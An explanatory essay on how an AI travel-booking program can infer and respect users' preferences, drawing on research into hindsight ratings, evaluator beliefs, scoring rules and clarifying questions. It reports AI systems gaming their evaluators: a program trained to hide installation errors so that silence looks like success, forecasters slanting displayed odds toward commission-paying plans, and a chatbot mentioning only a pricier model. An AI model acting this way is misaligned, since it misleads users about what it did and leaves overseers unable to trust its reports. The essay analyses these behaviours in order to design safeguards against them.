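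The forecasts can also lose their independence in less obvious ways. The world model may receive a description of the plan that contains part of the pitch, such as "take the reliable 7.40". If one network both writes the displays and runs the simulations, further training may make its predictions more optimistic. The evaluator may also remember the pitch. In RLHS, evaluators know both the outcome and the earlier conversation when they judge, so a charming chatbot might still get a better rating than a blunt one after the same result.

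The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that as the simulated period gets longer, a hindsight rating approaches the rating someone would give after seeing every consequence. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, the comparison between two programs can be off by up to 9 units when the evaluator sees no future steps. With 20 steps, it can be off by at most about 1.1. The theorem covers only consequences that come after the simulation ends, so it doesn't limit the error from a simulation that is wrong from the start.

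Even a correct outcome may not show that another option was better. Liang and colleagues describe a failure case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 model, and the hindsight check confirmed that it met the requirement. Similarly, a traveller who takes A and arrives on time can't tell from the trip that B was the better plan.

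Single simulated trips are also a poor way to compare the plans, because A is worth only $20 less than B on average, while one late arrival changes the result by $800. Showing the evaluator each plan's on-time rate over many simulated trips would be better.

How much a simulation helps may depend on what the evaluator already knows. *Augur* (2026) compared AI models' answers about 50 product and policy decisions with and without simulated reactions from the people affected. The simulation did not improve the answers enough to meet a standard set in advance, but it helped most when the models could infer least from the decision's title. The shoppers knew little about the products, so hindsight had a good chance of helping them. Regular passengers who know how often their train is late may benefit less.

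### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator may have false beliefs about the past as well as the future. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. They form beliefs about the rest and favour whatever seems best given those beliefs. If the designer assumes they saw everything, training produces a system that maximises how good its behaviour looks to them.

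Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, a system looks better than the truly best system and makes evaluators overestimate its results more on average. In *overjustification*, a system makes evaluators underestimate its results less on average than the truly best system would, but its results are worse. For example, a travel program might book a more expensive train because its live map shows the traveller that it is running on time, when the traveller would rather have saved the money.

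Their main theorem assumes that what happened determines what the evaluator sees. If ordinary training produces a system that isn't truly the best, and the truly best system wouldn't look best to the evaluator, then the trained system must show at least one of these faults. The reason is that

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

where all four are averages. The trained system has a higher apparent value than the best system and a lower true value, so the left side is larger for the trained system. It must therefore cause more overestimation or less underestimation. With its higher apparent value, more overestimation is deceptive inflation. With its lower true value, less underestimation is overjustification.

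In a small example, a program installs a driver on a computer and then tries to install a second piece of software. Installing only the driver is worth 1, and a visible failure of the second installation is worth −4. The program can also hide error messages, which makes a failure worth −5. An evaluator who sees no message about the second installation thinks there is a probability p that the program hid a failure. Otherwise, they think it never tried. To them, a missing message is worth

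(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

This is better than −4 whenever p is below 5/6, so training will teach the program to hide failures unless the evaluator is at least 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. In simulations, the program's behaviour changed exactly at the predicted thresholds.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the program behaved and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average, because they would allow for its tendency to hide failures. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic. A new user of a travel program, for example, cannot know how often similar programs exaggerate.

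### When knowing the beliefs is enough

An analyst who knows what evaluators believe after each observation can correct some of these errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs and choices, the choices determine the value of each possible course of events up to a constant and a remaining ambiguity. This ambiguity consists of all changes to the values that leave the evaluator's expected value the same after every possible observation. Sometimes no such changes exist, and the choices then determine the values up to a constant.

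Some ambiguity remains in the installation example because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the program was set to hide errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only a weighted average of the values they place on success with and without hidden errors. An analyst could wrongly assign a very high value to success with hidden errors and still fit every choice. A program trained on that estimate would hide errors even though the analyst had modelled the evaluator's beliefs correctly. In four tests where ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour, modelling the evaluator's beliefs succeeded in three. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the data were still ambiguous.

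When there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred values. The limit depends on how informative the observations are. If the traveller will pay up to $120 more for a believed advantage of 0.15, v is $800, and an analyst who assumes 0.14 will infer about $857. If the traveller will pay up to $40 more for a believed advantage of 0.05, v is still $800, but the same 0.01 error gives $1,000.

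Specifying a person's beliefs about every possible course of events is hard, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people judge by a limited set of features. Each feature has a value, and a person's rating of an option is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the person believes the feature is present. An analyst who knows these beliefs and the ratings can solve for the values.

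Their main theorem shows that an analyst can recover someone's preferences over everything that could happen if every feasible combination of features can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations the person believed they saw. Those beliefs do not have to be correct. If the analyst has no prior restrictions on the values, this condition is also necessary.

Suppose a missed connection could leave the traveller stranded overnight, but no display mentions this and it never occurs to them. Their choices will be the same whether being stranded would cost them $50 or $5,000, so we can't infer the cost from any number of these choices. Now suppose one display gives plan A a 0.02 chance of leaving them stranded, they believe it, and they will pay $10 less for A as a result. Being stranded would then cost them 10/0.02 = $500. This is correct even if the true chance is 0.04, because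 their choice depended on what they believed.

Lang and Forré give a similar example in which a reviewer overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code. Inferring the reviewer's preferences could then lead to a program being rewarded for writing flawed code. Adding a second piece of code with a flaw the reviewer notices solves the problem, even if they still overlook the first flaw.

The analyst doesn't need the exact model either. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of preferences and ratings that the true model can, and if the data leave no ambiguity in it. For example, an analyst may not know whether a traveller cares about any late arrival or only about being more than half an hour late. A model with separate values for short and long delays covers both cases. The broader model may need more varied menus, because it is always at least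 as ambiguous as the true model. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this in practice.

These results help an analyst learn from misled users, but they don't protect those users. They also depend on the analyst knowing how each display changed the user's beliefs, which is difficult if the program keeps finding new ways to persuade.

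### Checking the forecaster

One safeguard is to have a separate system make the forecasts and to score it on accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, (q − x)², where q is the forecast chance of arriving on time and x is 1 if the train is on time and 0 if it is late. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when q = p. A scoring rule like this one is called proper because a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

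The forecaster should not receive any of the commission. The penalty for a small exaggeration is almost zero, because squaring a small error makes it much smaller, while the gain in commission is roughly proportional to the exaggeration. A forecaster that receives any commission on A will therefore do best by exaggerating at least a little, however heavily errors are penalized.

Scoring only the plan the traveller takes can also create an incentive to slant the forecasts. The table gives the average scores in the travel example.

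| Display | Chance that the traveller takes A | Score if they take A | Score if they take B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.27 | 0.0900 | 0.1275 | 0.117 |
| Slanted | 0.95 | 0.0925 | 0.1300 | 0.094 |

The slanted forecasts are worse for both plans, but they get a better average score because they steer the traveller towards A, whose punctuality is easier to predict. The designer can prevent this by scoring both forecasts on every trip, since the train and the bus run whichever one the traveller takes. Scoring the forecast for a rejected plan is harder when nobody else will carry out that plan.

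An independent forecaster can still make honest mistakes, and a planner can exploit them. Suppose a planner drafts 50 equally good plans, and the forecaster's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The plan that looks best will be overrated by about 0.11 on average. The designer can reduce this bias by having a second forecaster reassess the leading plans, if it doesn't make the same errors.

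To keep the planner's sales pitch from influencing the simulator, the designer can send the simulator only the booking details, such as the train number and the connection time. The traveller will still read the pitch, though, and may believe it over the forecast.

Audits compare forecasts with what happened, so they can catch errors that the planner, the forecaster and the simulator all share. They have to examine each plan separately. In the travel example, the display overstates A by 0.05 and understates B by 0.05, so an audit that weighted the two equally would find an average error of zero. An auditor should compare the errors on plans that pay the company well with those on plans that don't.

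Small slants are hard to detect. If the program shows 0.92 for A and 0.83 for B, A's displayed advantage of 0.09 is enough to move the traveller from B to A, though each figure is wrong by only 0.02. An auditor needs about 900 trips on A and about 1,300 on B before an error of that size is twice its standard error. By then many travellers will have taken the wrong plan. Checking the numbers also won't reveal slanted wording, so the auditor should ask a sample of users what they expected after reading the display and compare their answers with the results.

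The designer can reduce the program's incentive to slant its forecasts by no longer rewarding it for being picked. The reward could instead be the chosen plan's estimated value to the user, calculated from the inferred v and an independent forecast. With accurate figures, the program would earn 540 when the traveller takes A and 560 when they take B, so it would gain nothing by steering them towards A. But if the designer had wrongly estimated v at $1,300, the program would earn 990 for A and 985 for B, and would again do better by overstating A.

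## Checking the inferred preferences and deciding whether to ask

A program that estimates v, the value of punctuality to the traveller, at $1,300 instead of $800 will choose plan A even if its forecasts are accurate and nobody pays it a commission. Its designer should therefore test the estimate before letting the program book trips without asking the traveller.

### Four checks

The first check is to put a plainly worse plan on some menus. Suppose plan D is the same seat on the same train as plan A, but costs $240 instead of $180. No value of v or degree of trust in the forecasts could justify picking D. Under the logit rule with the earlier sensitivity of 0.05 per dollar, the traveller would still take D instead of A about one time in twenty. One such pick is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but a traveller who takes D three times in ten is probably not reading the display. The program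 should explain the mistake rather than book the ticket.

A sensible pick here gives almost no information about v, as with any menu where one plan is plainly better. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found a similar result when AI agents predicted people's choices between lotteries. An agent that knew nothing about a person correctly predicted 65 per cent of their choices. Seeing the person's answers to two easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, raised this only to 68 per cent.

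The worse plan also has to be easy to recognise. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people whether they wanted to follow a rule against choosing a lottery that is worse in every respect. Of those who said yes, 85 per cent still chose such a lottery at least once in four questions, which the researchers had selected because people often get them wrong.

The second check is to leave some choices out of the estimation and see whether the estimate predicts them. The program might estimate v from fifteen menus and predict the picks from another five. Its predictions should be more accurate than guesses based on what most travellers choose, but they can't be perfect, because people are not perfectly consistent. When one plan looks $20 better, this traveller picks it only about 73 per cent of the time, so even predictions from the exact v would be wrong on about a quarter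 of such menus.

The inferred v can be wrong despite a good score if the held-back menus are too similar to the others. As shown earlier, a traveller with a v of $1,600 who believes only half of every displayed difference picks the same plans as one with a v of $800 who believes all of it. The designer should therefore also hold back some choices between guaranteed outcomes, such as whether to pay $1,000 more to arrive on time rather than late. Only the traveller with a v of $1,600 would pay.

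The third check is to have the traveller reconsider their choices. The program can point out that these choices imply they would pay up to $80 for a 0.10 better chance of arriving on time, and ask whether that seems right. It can also show them two picks that conflict. This may reveal careless picks and bad estimates, but not a wrong forecast, because someone who believes that A has a 0.15 advantage will keep preferring A however long they think about it.

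The fourth check is to see what better-informed people choose. Commuters who have used both routes for years know roughly how often each is late. Given the true chances, A is worth its price only to someone with v above $1,200. If nearly all these commuters take B and most newcomers take A, the newcomers may be expecting too much of A, or the experienced commuters may care less about punctuality. The designer can find out by showing a random half of the newcomers the experienced commuters' punctuality records. If that half switches to B, the newcomers were expecting too much of A.

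Economists compare the choices people actually make with their informed choices, the ones they would make if they understood what each option would bring. This traveller's informed choice is B, and picking A instead costs them $20 on average. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) mentions two ways to find people's informed choices. One is to observe people in conditions where they are known to pick what they most prefer, as in Allcott and Taubinsky's 2015 work on light bulbs. The other is to use experts as a reference group, as Bronnenberg and colleagues did in 2015 with pharmacists' purchases. The second method assumes that experts have the same preferences as other people and differ only in what they know.

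### Finding the cause of a bad result

A late arrival on plan A may be bad luck, since it happens on one trip in ten. If the program's picks keep disappointing the traveller, there are four likely causes. A hindsight rating would record the disappointment but not which cause was responsible.

| Cause | Test that exposes it | Example of a telling result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | Compare displayed chances with records of many trips | A's display says 0.95, but its trains are on time 90 per cent of the time |
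| Forecast not believed | Ask what the traveller expects after reading the display | The display gives A an advantage of 0.15, and the traveller expects 0.05 |
| Taste mispredicted | Ask what punctuality is worth when booking and again on the day | The answer is $1,400 when booking and $800 on the day |
| Preference misestimated | Predict held-back choices, including some between certain outcomes | The program predicts that the traveller won't pay $500 to be on time, and they do |

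The last test can also fail because of the second or third cause. A designer should rule those out before blaming the estimation.

### Which choices deserve respect

Using informed choice as a benchmark requires a rule for deciding which choices are informed enough. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, bases his rule on a distinction between direct judgements, which concern outcomes people care about for their own sake, and indirect judgements, which concern the options that lead to those outcomes. In his example, Norma likes bananas more than apples, and apples more than pears. Offered a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears, she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her indirect judgement about the boxes was faulty, although nothing was wrong with her direct judgement about the fruit.

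Bernheim would set aside a choice only if it rests on a misunderstanding of how options lead to outcomes. Under this rule, an analyst judging which plan is better would set aside the traveller's choice of A under the slanted forecast. The rule also covers mispredicted tastes, because people can misjudge how an outcome will make them feel, just as Norma misjudged the box. It does not allow an analyst to reduce v just because the traveller seems to worry too much about being late.

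A critic could object that nearly every choice we observe is indirect, and that human reasoning is too unreliable for any of these choices to count as evidence of preferences. Bernheim answers that behavioural research has found problems only in limited areas. This answer is more reassuring for a choice between train tickets than for a choice between long plans by an AI agent, because a user could misunderstand many of the steps in a long plan.

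Setting a choice aside also wastes evidence. As earlier examples showed, a mistaken pick can still put a bound on v if the observer knows what the traveller expected. Bernheim accepts that modelling the mistake is sometimes compelling, but warns that it requires a thorough understanding of how people choose, which analysts often lack. A reasonable compromise is for the program to use a mistaken pick only if it has measured what the traveller expected.

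The choices that remain may still conflict. Bernheim calls one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. When this rule doesn't settle how much an option is worth, he reports a range. If someone's selling price for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is asked, he concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

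A range for v is often enough to choose between the plans. Suppose the traveller's answers put v anywhere between $600 and $1,000, depending on the wording. A's true advantage of 0.05 is then worth $30 to $50, less than the extra $60 A costs, so B is better throughout the range. If A cost only $40 more, either plan could be better, and the program should let the traveller choose.

Goldin and Reck learn more from such conflicts by looking at many people. Suppose 40 per cent of customers share their data with a company when they have to opt in, 65 per cent do so when they have to opt out, and nobody rejects an option just because it is the default. The 40 per cent who opt in and the 35 per cent who opt out have both gone against the default, so the first group presumably wants to share and the second wants privacy. Together they make up the 75 per cent of customers who would choose the same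 way under both policies, and about 53 per cent of them (40/75) prefer sharing. The other 25 per cent follow the default, so the share of all customers who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent.

A travel program could do the same by randomly varying which plan comes first. But people who resist the default may differ from those who follow it. In pension data, Goldin and Reck found that employees influenced by the default were more likely to prefer enrolling. The method also fails if people make the same mistake however the options are presented. For example, a traveller who believes a forecast slanted toward plan A will pick A whether it comes first or second.

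Beshears and colleagues, whose distinction between revealed and normative preferences came up earlier, list six approaches to finding people's actual interests, which they would use together:

- structural estimation, which fits a model of preferences and mistakes to the choices
- active decisions, which people make without a default
- asymptotic choice, meaning what people choose once they have had plenty of experience
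- aggregated revealed preferences, which combine the choices of many people
- reported preferences, meaning what people say they want
- informed opinion, such as expert advice

The approaches have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine them. For instance, pooling many people's choices cancels out random mistakes, but not an error they all make because they read the same forecast.

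### Is there a preference to recover?

The underlying preferences that all these methods are meant to recover may not exist. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with perfect reasoning. They argue that these economists assume a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that neither psychology nor philosophy gives us good reason to believe in such an agent.

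One of their examples is that people value a coffee mug more once they own it. In the experiment they cite, the median value was $7.12 for owners and $3.12 for people choosing between a mug and money. Being told that you own a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, but it doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low. They make the same point about office workers who chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week when they were hungry. The time of day when someone places the order is a poor reason to choose differently, but this doesn't tell us whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the rational choice.

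They also imagine a SuperReasoner who has unlimited intelligence, memory, self-control and information but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake in a cafeteria if it is displayed prominently. Nothing in the SuperReasoner's description implies that he would be immune to this, since a prominent cake attracts attention and being attracted by it is not an error of reasoning. If he is not immune, removing all of Joe's errors might not reveal a fixed preference about cake.

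The objection is weaker when people are wrong about facts. Infante and colleagues accept that a household may be making a mistake if it chooses the more expensive of two tariffs for identical energy, because the prices rank the tariffs regardless of anyone's taste. The same applies to a traveller who pays $240 for a seat that is also on sale for $180. A traveller who believes a train is on time 95 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 90 per cent, is also wrong about a fact. The objection is much stronger for v, because no external fact makes $800 the right price for avoiding a late arrival. If the traveller's answer changes with the wording of the question, there may be no single figure to find.

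Bernheim's framework can accommodate this. He doubts that people already have complete preferences, and thinks they probably weigh the different aspects of an experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. Infante and colleagues think an earlier version of his approach, developed with Antonio Rangel, is similar to the one they criticise. But using a range for v does not require us to assume an inner agent with an exact figure in mind. The disadvantage of a range is that it sometimes does not determine which plan is better.

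### Letting people revise their choices

Another reply to the objection is to let people identify their own mistaken choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this with 110 people, mostly students. They first offered participants six rules of consistent choice. Under one rule, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. Participants could choose for themselves or let a rule determine the choice. They adopted these rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposite rules only about 10 per cent of the time, so they were not simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters proposed.

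The participants then chose between lotteries in 33 questions. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. They then saw each broken rule next to the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule or keep both. In 468 such cases, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47 per cent of the time, dropped the rule 13 per cent of the time and kept both 37 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they avoid saying this of violations in general.

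This average combines very different rates for different rules. Participants changed their choices in 78 per cent of conflicts with the rule about menus, but in only 34 per cent of conflicts with independence, the rule that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, should not change which of the two a person prefers. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit independence 31 per cent of the time, and changed them to fit its opposite equally often. The revisions towards independence are therefore poor evidence that the original choices were mistakes, because people may have been following whatever rule was on the screen.

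Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data, accounting for repeated violations by the same people. They found that participants revised more for the sensible rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases. These were the rule about menus and the transitivity rule, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They then tested the rule about menus on 451 new participants. Those who had adopted and broken the rule corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect seems real, but much smaller than the original 78 per cent suggests.

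Other studies also disagree about how common mistakes are. When Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to reconsider inconsistent choices about hypothetical retirement investments, the new choices were more consistent with almost all the rules. But Herweg, Hippel and colleagues estimate in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that about 70 per cent of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a complicated rule even when someone points it out. A person who does not resolve a conflict may therefore disagree with the rule or may not have understood it.

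A travel program should use this check for simple conflicts. Suppose a traveller picks A from a menu of A and B, but picks B when plan C is added. The program can show them both menus and ask whether they want to change either pick. It should also show some travellers pairs of picks that don't conflict. If travellers change these as often as conflicting picks, they are probably changing picks because they were asked. If a traveller leaves a real conflict alone, the program should keep a range of values for v.

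### Past choices or written instructions

Ellis and Huang compared inferring users' preferences from their choices with asking users to describe what they want. In their study, 267 adults in the United States each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They also made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from the old ones, and another tried to predict them from the written instructions.

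| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 past choices | 74% |
| A logit model of expected utility, fitted to the past choices | 75% |

Past choices were a slightly better guide than the instructions. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions. The simple logit model did as well as the AI agent, which is encouraging for a travel program that uses a logit model.

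The instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. When the AI wrote a description of each person's preferences from their past choices, predictions based on that description were 73 per cent correct. Past choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants and instructions for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. People were also poor judges of which approach suited them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent handed their decisions to the agent that predicted their choices better, which is not significantly more than half.

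A user's choices often conflict with their instructions, and an agent that has both must decide which to follow. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Designers should not leave this decision to the model. If a traveller writes "always get me the cheapest ticket" but regularly pays $60 more for a punctual train, the program should ask about the discrepancy.

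These results concern lotteries with stated odds, which participants had little reason to doubt. When users doubt or misread forecasts, their past choices will reflect those errors, and an agent that predicts the choices well will repeat them. Ellis and Huang measured whether the agent chose what the person would have chosen, which is not always what is best for them. Written instructions can help because they can give the agent information about outcomes that doesn't depend on a forecast. For example, a user might write that they would lose a contract if they were late.

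### When a question is worth asking

Even a well-tested estimate leaves some uncertainty about v, and the program could always ask another question. Whether it should depends on what the answer could change:

value of a question = expected utility of choosing after the answer − expected utility of choosing now

Suppose the program now has the true chances of arriving on time. A is then better than B by 0.05v − 60 dollars.

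| Value of punctuality (v) | A's value minus B's |
|---|---|
| $300 | −$45 |
| $800 | −$20 |
| $1,500 | +$15 |

If the program has inferred that v is either $300 or $800, asking which is worth nothing for this booking, because B is better either way. Now suppose v is $1,500 with probability 0.2 and $800 otherwise. If the program doesn't ask, it should book B. A perfect answer would lead it to switch to A one time in five and gain $15 each time, so the answer is worth 0.2 × $15 = $3. If the traveller would pay more than $3 to avoid answering, the program should book B without asking.

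Real answers are sometimes wrong. If the traveller's answer identifies the right value nine times in ten, the program will switch to A correctly with probability 0.18 and wrongly with probability 0.08. The question is then worth 0.18 × 15 − 0.08 × 20 = $1.10. If the answer is right only eight times in ten, the expected loss from switching wrongly exceeds the expected gain from switching correctly, so the program should ignore the answer and has no reason to ask.

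A program that asked whatever would reduce its uncertainty most would often ask the wrong question. It is more uncertain when $300 and $800 are equally likely than when $800 has a probability of 0.8 and $1,500 has 0.2, but only the second uncertainty affects the choice here. The first may affect a later choice. If A cost only $20 more, it would be better for a v of $800 and worse for a v of $300, so a perfect answer would be worth $2.50. Because v carries over from trip to trip, the program should also count an answer's value for future bookings.

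Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this calculation into an assistant called REVOIR. It uses a language model to propose several things the user might want and judge how well each fits the conversation so far. It then simulates the user's likely answers to a question and estimates how much better it could act after each one. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting immediately is large enough to justify taking the user's time.

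In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent of those preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Much of that gain came from the examples, because without them REVOIR only matched that assistant, though it asked about one-eleventh as many questions.

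In a second task, the assistants answered ambiguous questions. A version of REVOIR designed to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked more questions. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think did not solve the problem either, and generally led them to ask fewer questions.

REVOIR also allows for users who correct the assistant after it acts. Suppose the traveller can change a booking free of charge, and that answering a question or correcting a booking takes $2 of effort. Asking first is worth $3 − $2 = $1. Booking B and telling the traveller is worth 0.2 × ($15 − $2) = $2.60, because only a traveller who wants A has to respond. Even if half of those travellers missed the message, booking first would be worth $1.30. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in the second task, REVOIR was the only method tested that then needed fewer questions and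 corrections in total. If the ticket is non-refundable, the assistant has to ask first or risk booking the wrong one.

The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers say testing with real people is an important next step. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may reject a question that would be useful only together with a second one.

A more basic limitation is that a program calculates the value of a question from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. In the earlier example where v was either $300 or $800, the program that assumed full trust put the probability of $800 at 0.07 instead of 0.26. If A now costs only $20 more than B, a perfect answer about v is worth $3.70, but this program will value it at $1.40. If asking costs $2, the program won't ask, so it won't discover its mistake. The designer can reduce this risk by having the program ask on a small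 random share of trips, regardless of the calculated value.
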